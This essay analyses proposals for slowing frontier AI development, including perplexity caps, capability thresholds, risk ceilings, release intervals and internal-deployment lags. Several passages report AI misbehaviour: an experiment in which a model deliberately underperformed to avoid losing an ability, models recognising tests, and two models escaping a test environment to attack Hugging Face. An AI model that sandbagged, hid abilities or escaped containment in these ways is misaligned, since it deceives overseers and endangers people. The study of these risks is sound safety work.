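Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's tokenizer, the program that splits the text, divides a passage into 250 tokens, and its model averages 0.80 per token. Another company's tokenizer divides the same passage into 320 shorter tokens, and its model averages 0.625.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per byte |
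|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 250 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Company B | 320 | 0.625 | 200 | 0.20 |

The two models have the same total loss, so they predict the passage equally well. But under a common limit of 0.70 per token, company A could keep training, while company B would already have passed the limit. A company close to the limit could also avoid it by switching to longer tokens, without making its model any worse.

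The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the passage. If the passage is 1,000 bytes long, both models have a loss of 0.20 per byte.

David Manheim, who helped classify the variants of Goodhart's law, raised this problem on the day Pachocki's post appeared. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), he writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Three OpenAI researchers soon replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. Manheim agreed that the wording allowed for the adjustment, but objected that a good-faith effort shouldn't leave rivals to explain why the rule would be unfair to them.

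The same problem may affect OpenAI's graph. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens, the uncorrected figures would understate the progress between those two models and so overstate the later acceleration.

Measuring loss per byte doesn't make companies fully comparable, because a model predicts best the kind of text it trained on. A company that trains heavily on code will look stronger on a sample of code than one that trains on novels. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, therefore used simple benchmarks instead of loss on a fixed dataset to compare models trained on different data. In their small training runs, data improvements from 2019 to 2025 made training 12 times as efficient, while model improvements made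 it 3.7 times as efficient. If that holds for large models, most of the progress comes from changes in data, which are also the changes that make loss hardest to compare. A shared sample covering many kinds of text would reduce the distortion, but companies could then choose their training data to score well on it.

### What pretraining loss misses

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and awkward figures about OpenAI's models. Faisal reports them as follows, with capability scored on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

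| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year, but their losses are nearly the same. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

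Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52% as fast as the open weight frontier* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on log-perplexity. It compares open-weight reasoning models released at different times whose base models have the same perplexity. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a permanent cap would slow growth from 14 ECI points a year to about 7 (range 5 to 10.5).

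Ivanov treats a halving as the most that a cap could achieve, because his models come from a time when companies could improve both stages of training. Under a cap, they would put more effort into the uncapped stage. Kaplan expects this too, and thinks it could be dangerous, since reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that two things deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance: how much of the work of building new models AI does, and how well people can monitor it. Kaplan's counterproposal similarly combines a capability score taken after all training, such as the ECI, with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures.

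### Making a model look worse

Companies normally try to make their models score well, but under a limit on measured capability they would want a capable model that scores badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) gives a comic example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable. But it gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text would make its log-perplexity infinite and the model would comply with any perplexity limit.

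An auditor would notice that trick immediately. Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions and suggest that auditors read the training code and data, then briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. They are less sure what should count as cheating. A company might have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing text, and either could worsen the score on ordinary next-token prediction.

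The AI researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, thinks it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Manheim concedes that sabotage would be trivial on a known dataset, but thinks the loss of a pretrained model is harder to game than most other plausible measures. Both consider a limit on pretraining alone insufficient. Stein-Perlman would rather cap research compute, while Manheim would stop all training until there are agreed rules.

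Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal. They analysed a simple version, in which companies train no model with lower log-perplexity than today's for at least a few months, and judged it good but worse than their own alternatives. Today's pretrained models may already be strong enough that further reinforcement learning alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build something smarter despite the cap. Companies would also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. But Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily, and that a flawed standard could be amended later. Two of the four weaknesses Pachocki identifies, the unknown floor and the distance from practical tests, matter little to them because those weaknesses affect when to start slowing down, and Larsen and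 colleagues would start now. Their argument depends on the first limit leading to others. If companies could cite it as proof that they had already slowed down, it might do more harm than good, though Larsen and colleagues think this unlikely.

### Limiting a score that doesn't exist yet

Before training, a company can only forecast whether a model will exceed a limit on capability. A limit on log-perplexity is easier to apply, because a company can measure log-perplexity at any point during pretraining and stop when it reaches the limit. Measuring the ECI requires a model that can follow instructions and attempt tasks, which usually means waiting for at least some reinforcement learning. From then on, a rule could require companies to test saved versions of the model at regular intervals and to stop training when one reaches the permitted score.

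The tests would need fixed conditions, because the same model scores higher with better tools or more time to think. Otherwise, a company could keep a model under the limit by testing it with few tokens, then run it with many. Some models also recognise tests and may underperform on them. Even an accurate score can go out of date, because better tools may raise a model's score months after it was finished. The regulator would then have to decide whether the increase counts against the next year's allowance.

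Suppose the limit is 8 points a year and a company can forecast its next model's score to within 5 points. To be sure of complying, it would have to aim for a gain of only 3 points. Few companies would accept that, so the rule needs to allow for honest mistakes. One way is to have a company that overshoots wait for the permitted score to catch up. If a company waits a year and its new model scores 14 points higher than the last, it would have to withhold the model for another nine months. A larger overshoot would mean a longer wait, which gives companies a reason to take smaller steps.

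The rule delays the model's use for those nine months, but the model already exists, and a thief who copied it would have all 14 points immediately.

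## Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A limit on a general score treats every point of progress alike, whether it comes from better translation or better advice on making weapons. A capability threshold applies to one dangerous ability, and a developer whose model has that ability needs certain safeguards before going further. Most leading AI companies have written such rules for themselves.

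### If-then rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal rule as one based on two measurements: how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. When the danger passes a set level, the safeguards must reach a required level of effectiveness. If they can't, the company pauses development or deployment until they can.

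*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023, gives the first goal of these rules as making companies work urgently on safeguards. If that failed, model development would slow down.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems trusted with enough access to commit serious sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research. For each, Anthropic lists both what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel weapons, it plans to apply its existing protections to more kinds of request and to send policymakers recommendations about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a well-funded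 group couldn't reliably trick the model or misuse a stolen copy. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to its recommended industry standards.

Until February 2026, the policy could stop training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in a complete rewrite, reasoning that if careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It now commits itself to delaying development in only two situations, both involving models past the threshold for automated research:

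- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.
- Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic's are weaker.

Outside these cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing. The first case looks unlikely when OpenAI can match Anthropic's best capability score within about a week. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

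The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards. The framework could therefore stop training, but only at Critical. The 2025 revision also dropped persuasion from the tracked risks and allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

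Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mainly controls the use of models. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" should get tighter security and a review of its safety argument before public launch. That revision added a level for harmful manipulation and extended the reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. The first version, in 2024, mentioned pausing development if safeguards weren't ready.

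### What twelve frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 51%.

The low scores are due in large part to vagueness. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Companies hedged the most important decisions, including whether to pause, with phrases such as "may consider". Some had also weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

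The scores measure written commitments, which may be better or worse than what companies do, and Anthropic has since replaced the framework that scored highest. The wording still has legal consequences, because California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly what would count as a violation, and a commitment only to consider a measure is hard to violate. Companies also have a reason to promise less, because the law enforces whatever they choose to promise.

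### A gate sets an order, not a speed

Even a precise and binding threshold requires only that the safeguards come before the next step. Suppose a company needs C months to build a model that crosses the threshold and S months to build the required safeguards, and starts both on the same day. If the safeguards take longer, the threshold delays the model by S − C months. Otherwise, it causes no delay.

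Here the model takes six months.

| | Safeguards take 4 months | Safeguards take 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Company finishes the model | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Company may release it | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| Training of a stronger successor may begin, if the gate covers only release | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Training of a stronger successor may begin, if the gate also covers training | Month 6 | Month 12 |

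In the left-hand case, the gate does not affect timing. If the company doubled its research speed and finished the model in month 3, the gate would delay release by one month, and the model would still come out two months earlier than before. In the right-hand case, the gate delays release by six months, but a gate on release alone still lets the company train stronger models and use them internally. Once the safeguards are ready, nothing in either case limits how fast the company can advance to the next threshold.

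Companies also have some control over S, because a crude safeguard takes less time to build than a precise one. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", although this meant blocking some users' harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology.

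Some safeguards take much longer. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic finished in October, after about seven and a half months of work and nearly three months early. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 at intervals of ten to twelve weeks, and none of them required a new safeguard of this size. If each had required one, and work on it had started only after the previous release, the intervals would have roughly tripled.

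By the end of November, Anthropic thought its safeguards were falling behind, so it paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had already written in an October roadmap that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the speed of development (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

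### Judging a biology threshold

Someone also has to decide when a model has reached a gate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts whose skill is the main obstacle to making a new one. The full definition of CB-2 refers to a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise need to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, and to a weapon that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19.

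In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of its newest model with fewer safeguards, was below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence. Participants used the model on two research scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

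On these results, Mythos 5.2 would have crossed a threshold of ten working days saved but fallen well short of one set at a feasibility score of 5. Anthropic published neither figure as a threshold, nor any other. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what number would have changed it. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

The judgement had been uncertain for months. In June Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, which reviewed the September decision independently, noted that it relied heavily on trials with human participants. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May.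 Trials with experts probably reflect the real danger better than automated questions do, but they are slow to organise, which is a problem when a new model arrives every ten weeks.

A different answer in November would not have changed the pace of development much. Under the current policy, crossing CB-2 would have required Anthropic to extend its filters and write its recommendations to policymakers, but Anthropic could have continued training.

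### When the threshold has a number

A numerical threshold can still be hard to judge. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI systems could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold each year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year to meet the threshold. Doubling is hard to establish because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI's help.

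In a document published in August, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. The private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, which read the private version, calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97, but the uncertainty in any such estimate is much larger than the 0.03 gap. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

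On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published its judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) explains that both can be true, because one judgement concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. He also sees good reason to count expectations, because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place, so a company that waits for them will decide too late. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which models it had in mind, how much faster it expected to progress, or when.

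Once the threshold is met, Anthropic has to record and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such models. It doesn't have to slow down unless one of the two conditions about competitors applies.

### Developers grading themselves

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk report is adequate and how the company will respond. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for proceeding depends heavily on competitors' models being risky too. This arrangement is comparatively strong, since only Anthropic, of the companies that Stelling and colleagues examined, documented an executive role dedicated to risk. Even so, one of the two decision-makers is also responsible for the company's commercial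 success.

The company that applies a threshold can also rewrite it. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026, and its novel-weapons threshold in May, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. The July revision specified that the threshold isn't met if AI's contribution merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic published its reasons and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These revisions may all be honest improvements, but an outsider has trouble telling an improvement from a weakening. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will move the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects developers to be cautious when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he's right, the threshold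 has little effect on what the company decides.

Outside reviewers can expose weak reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company hadn't adequately supported this conclusion. METR could publish its disagreement but had no power to stop the company.

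### Safety cases and models that recognise tests

As thresholds become harder to judge, companies rely more on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues list three usual arguments: the model cannot cause the harm, safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it, or the model is unlikely to try.

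Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that Anthropic would probably catch or limit most of the harm that did occur. This structure lets a critic attack a particular claim and see which conclusions depend on it. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, and Claude is one of the systems whose safety is in question.

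Several of those claims depend on tests, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. It might hide an ability, leading its developer to place it below a threshold it has crossed. Or it might behave well only while it thinks someone is watching. Anthropic's August case lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research showed that a model could underperform to avoid the consequences of a threshold. It gave models an arithmetic test and a document from which they could learn that a score above 50% would lead the developer to remove their arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when doing well had good consequences and 34% when it had bad ones, though nobody had told it to fail. The experiment shows that a rule restricting capable models gives the model, as well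 as the company, a possible reason to make the model's score too low. It doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary tests, because it made the incentive easy to see.

Brief extra training can reveal some hidden abilities, but hidden motives are harder to reveal, because training a model to pass a test of its conduct may only teach it to recognise the test. This problem grows as models improve. Once a model can clearly cause serious harm, its developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to do so, and must rely on safeguards and on evidence about the model's intentions, which is the evidence that a model's ability to recognise tests undermines most.

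### Limiting risk directly

All of these thresholds are proxies for the probability of disaster. The AI Futures Project proposes limiting that probability itself. The government would appoint several outside risk assessors and give them the same access as an employee at each company. Each assessor would forecast the risk from a company's operations over a specific future period. A weighted average of the forecasts, with the same weights for every company, would have to stay below a maximum.

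The project illustrates this with the example that Gan borrowed for his model, in which 18 months of AI development at full speed carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With good regulation, the project thinks the US could get the risk down to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If p is the risk each company creates per month, and the risks are independent, the chance of getting through all 54 without a takeover is (1 − p)⁵⁴. Setting this to 60% gives

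p = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.0094

or about 1% per company per month. The same calculation for 75% gives about 2.5%, so the ceiling would require companies to cut their monthly risk by more than half. The 1% is an average. Because the early months are probably safer than the later ones, the project would set the maximum for any single month somewhat higher.

However, the period lasts 18 months at full speed, and a binding ceiling would presumably lengthen it, so a monthly limit would allow more total risk.

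| Companies | Months | Total risk at 1% per company per month | Monthly ceiling needed for a 40% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 18 | 42% | 0.94% |
| 3 | 30 | 60% | 0.57% |
| 5 | 18 | 60% | 0.57% |

If the ceiling stretched the period to 30 months and companies used their full allowance throughout, the total risk would be 60%, slightly closer to the unregulated 75% than to the intended 40%. Adding two companies without lengthening the period would have the same effect. A regulator could prevent the increase from a longer period by limiting each company's total risk for the whole period, to about 16% in the original example, however long it lasted. The combined risk in each case would be lower if the companies' risks were linked, for instance because they all used the same flawed training method.

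### One per cent and one in a billion

The AI Futures Project admits that its ceiling is enormously high. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight hour. A ceiling of 1% per month is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be vastly worse than a plane crash. Meeting the aviation standard for 18 months would limit the three AI companies' total risk to about one in 25,000.

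The two figures also rest on very different evidence. Engineers can test parts of an aircraft until they break, combine the failure rates, and compare the result with long records of actual flights. An assessor of takeover risk has no past takeovers to count. A company would have an 83% chance of operating for 18 months without disaster if its true monthly risk were 1%, and a 58% chance if it were 3%. The regulator would therefore learn very little from such a record about whether the company's risk was three times the limit.

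Outside assessments so far have mostly not included such numbers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the AI Futures Project points out that it contains no quantitative estimates of risk. Anthropic changed its description of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" over the summer. A regulator couldn't determine from either phrase whether the company's risk was under 1% a month.

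### Why anyone would want a risk ceiling

An advantage of limiting risk is that companies could meet the limit by becoming safer as well as by slowing down. Suppose a company can choose between two training methods, one of which is ten times less efficient but much easier to monitor. Using the less efficient method would be a serious handicap under a compute limit, but it might allow the company to continue under a risk ceiling. The company could also reduce risk by monitoring AI agents more closely, or by withdrawing a model from internal use after catching it trying to pass its own goals to its successor. None of these measures would help it meet a limit on compute or capability.

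Unlike a constant cap on the share of research compute, a risk ceiling would also tend to slow companies most when the danger is greatest. Of the variables that regulators might choose, risk is by definition the closest to what they want to reduce, which makes it the most relevant to safety. However, it is hard to measure and can be gamed.

Assessors would disagree, and a company near the ceiling would gain a lot by changing one assessor's mind. Suppose three assessors with equal weights estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.3%, 0.6% and 2.7%. The average is 1.2%, so the company must reduce its risk or stop. If it persuades the most worried assessor to lower the estimate to 2%, the average falls to 0.97% and the company may carry on, although its models haven't changed. Using the median would reduce any one assessor's influence, but it would also mean ignoring a lone assessor who had noticed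 something the others missed.

The company could also manipulate the evidence by training its models to look safer than they are, a practice the AI Futures Project wants companies to disclose. A government could abuse the system by pressuring assessors to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit is much harder to manipulate in this way because it applies equally to every company, and an auditor can compare a company's actual compute with the permitted amount.

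Even accurate monthly forecasts might leave out the benefit of research that makes AI safer only years later, or fail to attribute to a company the danger it creates when a rival steals or copies its model. The definition of the disaster is also unsettled. A regulator could define it as the moment when a company's chief executive can no longer shut down the company's data centres, or wait for something far more obvious, but by then the government might have lost the ability to intervene.

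The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk ceiling is the best of its four proposals but needs the most preparation. It fears that a badly run version could displace limits that are harder to game. A government that had accepted an assessor's risk estimate of 0.9% would struggle to justify also restricting a company's compute.

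## Release dates and delays on internal use

The date a company releases a model is the easiest of the candidate variables to observe. Customers and rivals notice a release immediately, and anyone can look up its date without inspecting the company's computers. By contrast, assessors can argue for months about a probability of disaster.

A limit on release cadence would set a minimum time between one frontier release and the next from the same company. It would mainly control when people can use more capable systems, and would only indirectly affect when those systems first exist. OpenAI staggered a release as early as 2019, when it published versions of the language model GPT-2 over nine months because it feared misuse. A minimum interval would instead space out successive models.

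### A minimum interval

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* describes how companies could adopt such a limit by agreement. A frontier release would be the first public deployment of a model above an agreed capability or compute threshold, excluding minor updates and patches. Each company would delay its next frontier release by two weeks, then add two weeks to the minimum interval after every release until the interval reached perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. The companies would spend the extra time on outside testing and on publishing summaries of the risks. If one of them cheated, the others could shorten their intervals again, which is easier than restarting after a halt.

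Suppose a company releases a model every 6 weeks and the ceiling is 12 weeks. The intervals between its releases grow to 8, 10 and then 12 weeks, so over the next 54 weeks it releases five models instead of nine. The same ceiling would hardly have affected Anthropic in 2026, because Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 came out 10 to 12 weeks apart. A 24-week ceiling would have at least doubled those intervals.

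The interval applies to each company separately, so the public would still see new models much more often than once per interval. Five companies that each release a frontier model every 12 weeks would together release one about every 17 days.

### What counts as a release

A regulator can easily date a release but may struggle to decide whether one has happened.

Companies can improve a model without changing its name. Suppose an update counts as a release only if it raises the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by at least 3 points. A company could make five updates of 2 points each and gain 10 points without a release. The regulator could instead compare each update with the last version that counted as a release, so the second update would count because it brings the total gain to 4 points. But a single model's ECI score can be uncertain by several points, so many of these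 decisions would be guesses. Companies can also make a model more useful without changing the model itself. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology blocks, users could do things with it that they couldn't do before.

One model can also have two names. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) describes Fable 5 as essentially a locked-down version of Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use. Anthropic introduced both on the same date. If it had introduced Mythos in June and Fable in September, a regulator who treated them as two models would have made the company wait twice for one piece of work. Treating them as one model could have let Fable reach the general public without any wait, and would give companies a reason to present a new model as another version of an old one.

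Previews complicate the definition, which depends on the first public deployment. A company could give a preview to 5,000 businesses and claim that the model isn't public. If previews counted, a company could start the interval by showing each model to a few customers as early as possible, and much of the interval would have passed by the time everyone else got access.

A company can earn money from a model that it never releases. It might use the model to search clients' software for security flaws and sell them the reports, or train a smaller public model on its answers. In both cases, the unreleased model affects the outside world but has no release date. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* concedes that an agreement would probably still need compute or capability thresholds to decide which releases count. A rule based on release dates therefore has many of the same measurement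 problems as the other variables, even though the date itself needs no measurement.

### What longer intervals change

Longer intervals between releases give people more time to prepare, but they make each new model a bigger step. The table assumes that a company's best internal model improves by 14 ECI points a year and that each release is the best model the company has that day.

| Interval between releases | Gain at each release | Average time since the last release |
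|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.6 points | 3 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 3.2 points | 6 weeks |
| 24 weeks | 6.5 points | 12 weeks |

Moving from a 6-week release interval to a 24-week one puts the public, on average, nine weeks further behind the company. This added delay occurs only once, and public capability then rises by 14 points a year as before, but in fewer and larger steps. A school system or government agency that needs months to write new guidance would probably welcome the longer gaps between releases. A team defending a computer network may benefit less than expected from 24 weeks without a new threat if the next model can find many more flaws than the last.

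Later releases also delay copying by rivals, because outsiders can't collect the answers they need to distill a model until they have access to it. The AI Futures Project estimates the US lead over China at roughly four to eight months, and attributes much of China's progress to distilling American models and using algorithms that American companies discovered. An interval between releases would slow distillation, but it wouldn't stop anyone from stealing an unreleased model or the methods behind it. The project considers American companies far from secure against a foreign state.

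The effect of lost revenue on development is harder to predict. A company that releases later earns less from each new model, and investors may give it less money for the next one, so a limit on release could slow development too. But customers still pay for the existing models, and chips keep getting cheaper for reasons that have little to do with any one release. Holding a model back can also speed up research for a while. If serving it would have taken 10 of a company's 100 units of compute, and research already has 60, moving those 10 units to research increases research compute by a sixth. Anthropic usually contracts for computing a year or more ahead, so a delay of a few weeks would mostly free chips it had already committed to, while a delay of a year might reduce how many it could buy.

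### Models that nobody outside can use

A limit on releases does not cover models that a company uses only internally. In November 2026, Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

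Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did so would never violate a minimum interval between frontier releases, but it could keep using its models to build their successors. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton uses a chart published by METR to estimate the gap between internal and public models at Anthropic. From late February to late September 2026, the best model that most employees could use averaged about 5 points ahead of the best public one on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. If those points are comparable to Epoch AI's, and progress was about 20 points a year, the public was around three months behind.

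The government widened this gap on 12 June, days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, by ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

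For nearly three weeks, the public went back to older models, while the order's wording meant Anthropic's American staff could keep using the new ones. When Brinton includes the suspension in his calculation, the average gap rises to 5.4 points. The change is small, but it shows that restricting public access widens the gap when internal work continues.

Officials then turned to OpenAI. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they judged that GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had prompted the order against Anthropic, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and divide access into restricted tiers. The attack on Hugging Face that summer involved two OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment. One was a version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had just released. The more capable one was a research prototype that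 OpenAI said it had never intended to release. Afterwards OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

### Keeping new models out of research

A regulator could instead limit which models a company may use for AI research. This affects when more capable systems first exist, because new models help build their successors.

Brinton proposes linking the two kinds of limit in the simplest way, by letting companies use only publicly released models for their own research. On the figures above, this would have put Anthropic's researchers about three months behind the model they had. It would also have made the June suspension a limit on research, since staff would have lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Brinton doesn't think the rule would be enough by itself. It would reward a company for releasing a model before it was ready, and a company could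 technically release a model at a price nobody would pay.

A deployment lag instead restricts models by age. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If the rule began in December 2026, researchers would have to go back to models that finished training by early March. Companies could still sell newer models during the wait. The public would then get each model before companies could use it for AI research, which would reverse the current order.

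The project also sees a safety benefit. A model able to sabotage AI research or make its successor loyal to itself would have no chance to do so for its first nine months. Testers could use that time to find out what the model was like, though they might not succeed.

A freeze bars companies from doing research with any model above a fixed capability level. Suppose the best model scores 174 now and the frontier keeps rising by 20 points a year. Under a nine-month lag, researchers start with a model at 159, reach 174 after nine months and have one at 199 after two years. Under a freeze at 174, they can use today's best model immediately but never anything better. The lag is stricter for the first nine months, and the freeze is stricter after that. The AI Futures Project thinks one country alone could hold the level constant only if that level were fairly high, presumably because foreign companies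 would eventually catch up.

A lag also needs a starting point, which is hard to choose when companies produce many versions of a model during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights (its adjustable numbers). For a set number of days afterwards, the company may use that version only for safety testing. The wait would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90. Since any change to the weights changes the hash, the company can't register a weak version and later substitute a stronger one.

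The company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang rejects a ban on further training because companies would then submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused. The rule would apply as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If each version were compared only with the one before it, a company could avoid the rule by making many small improvements. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

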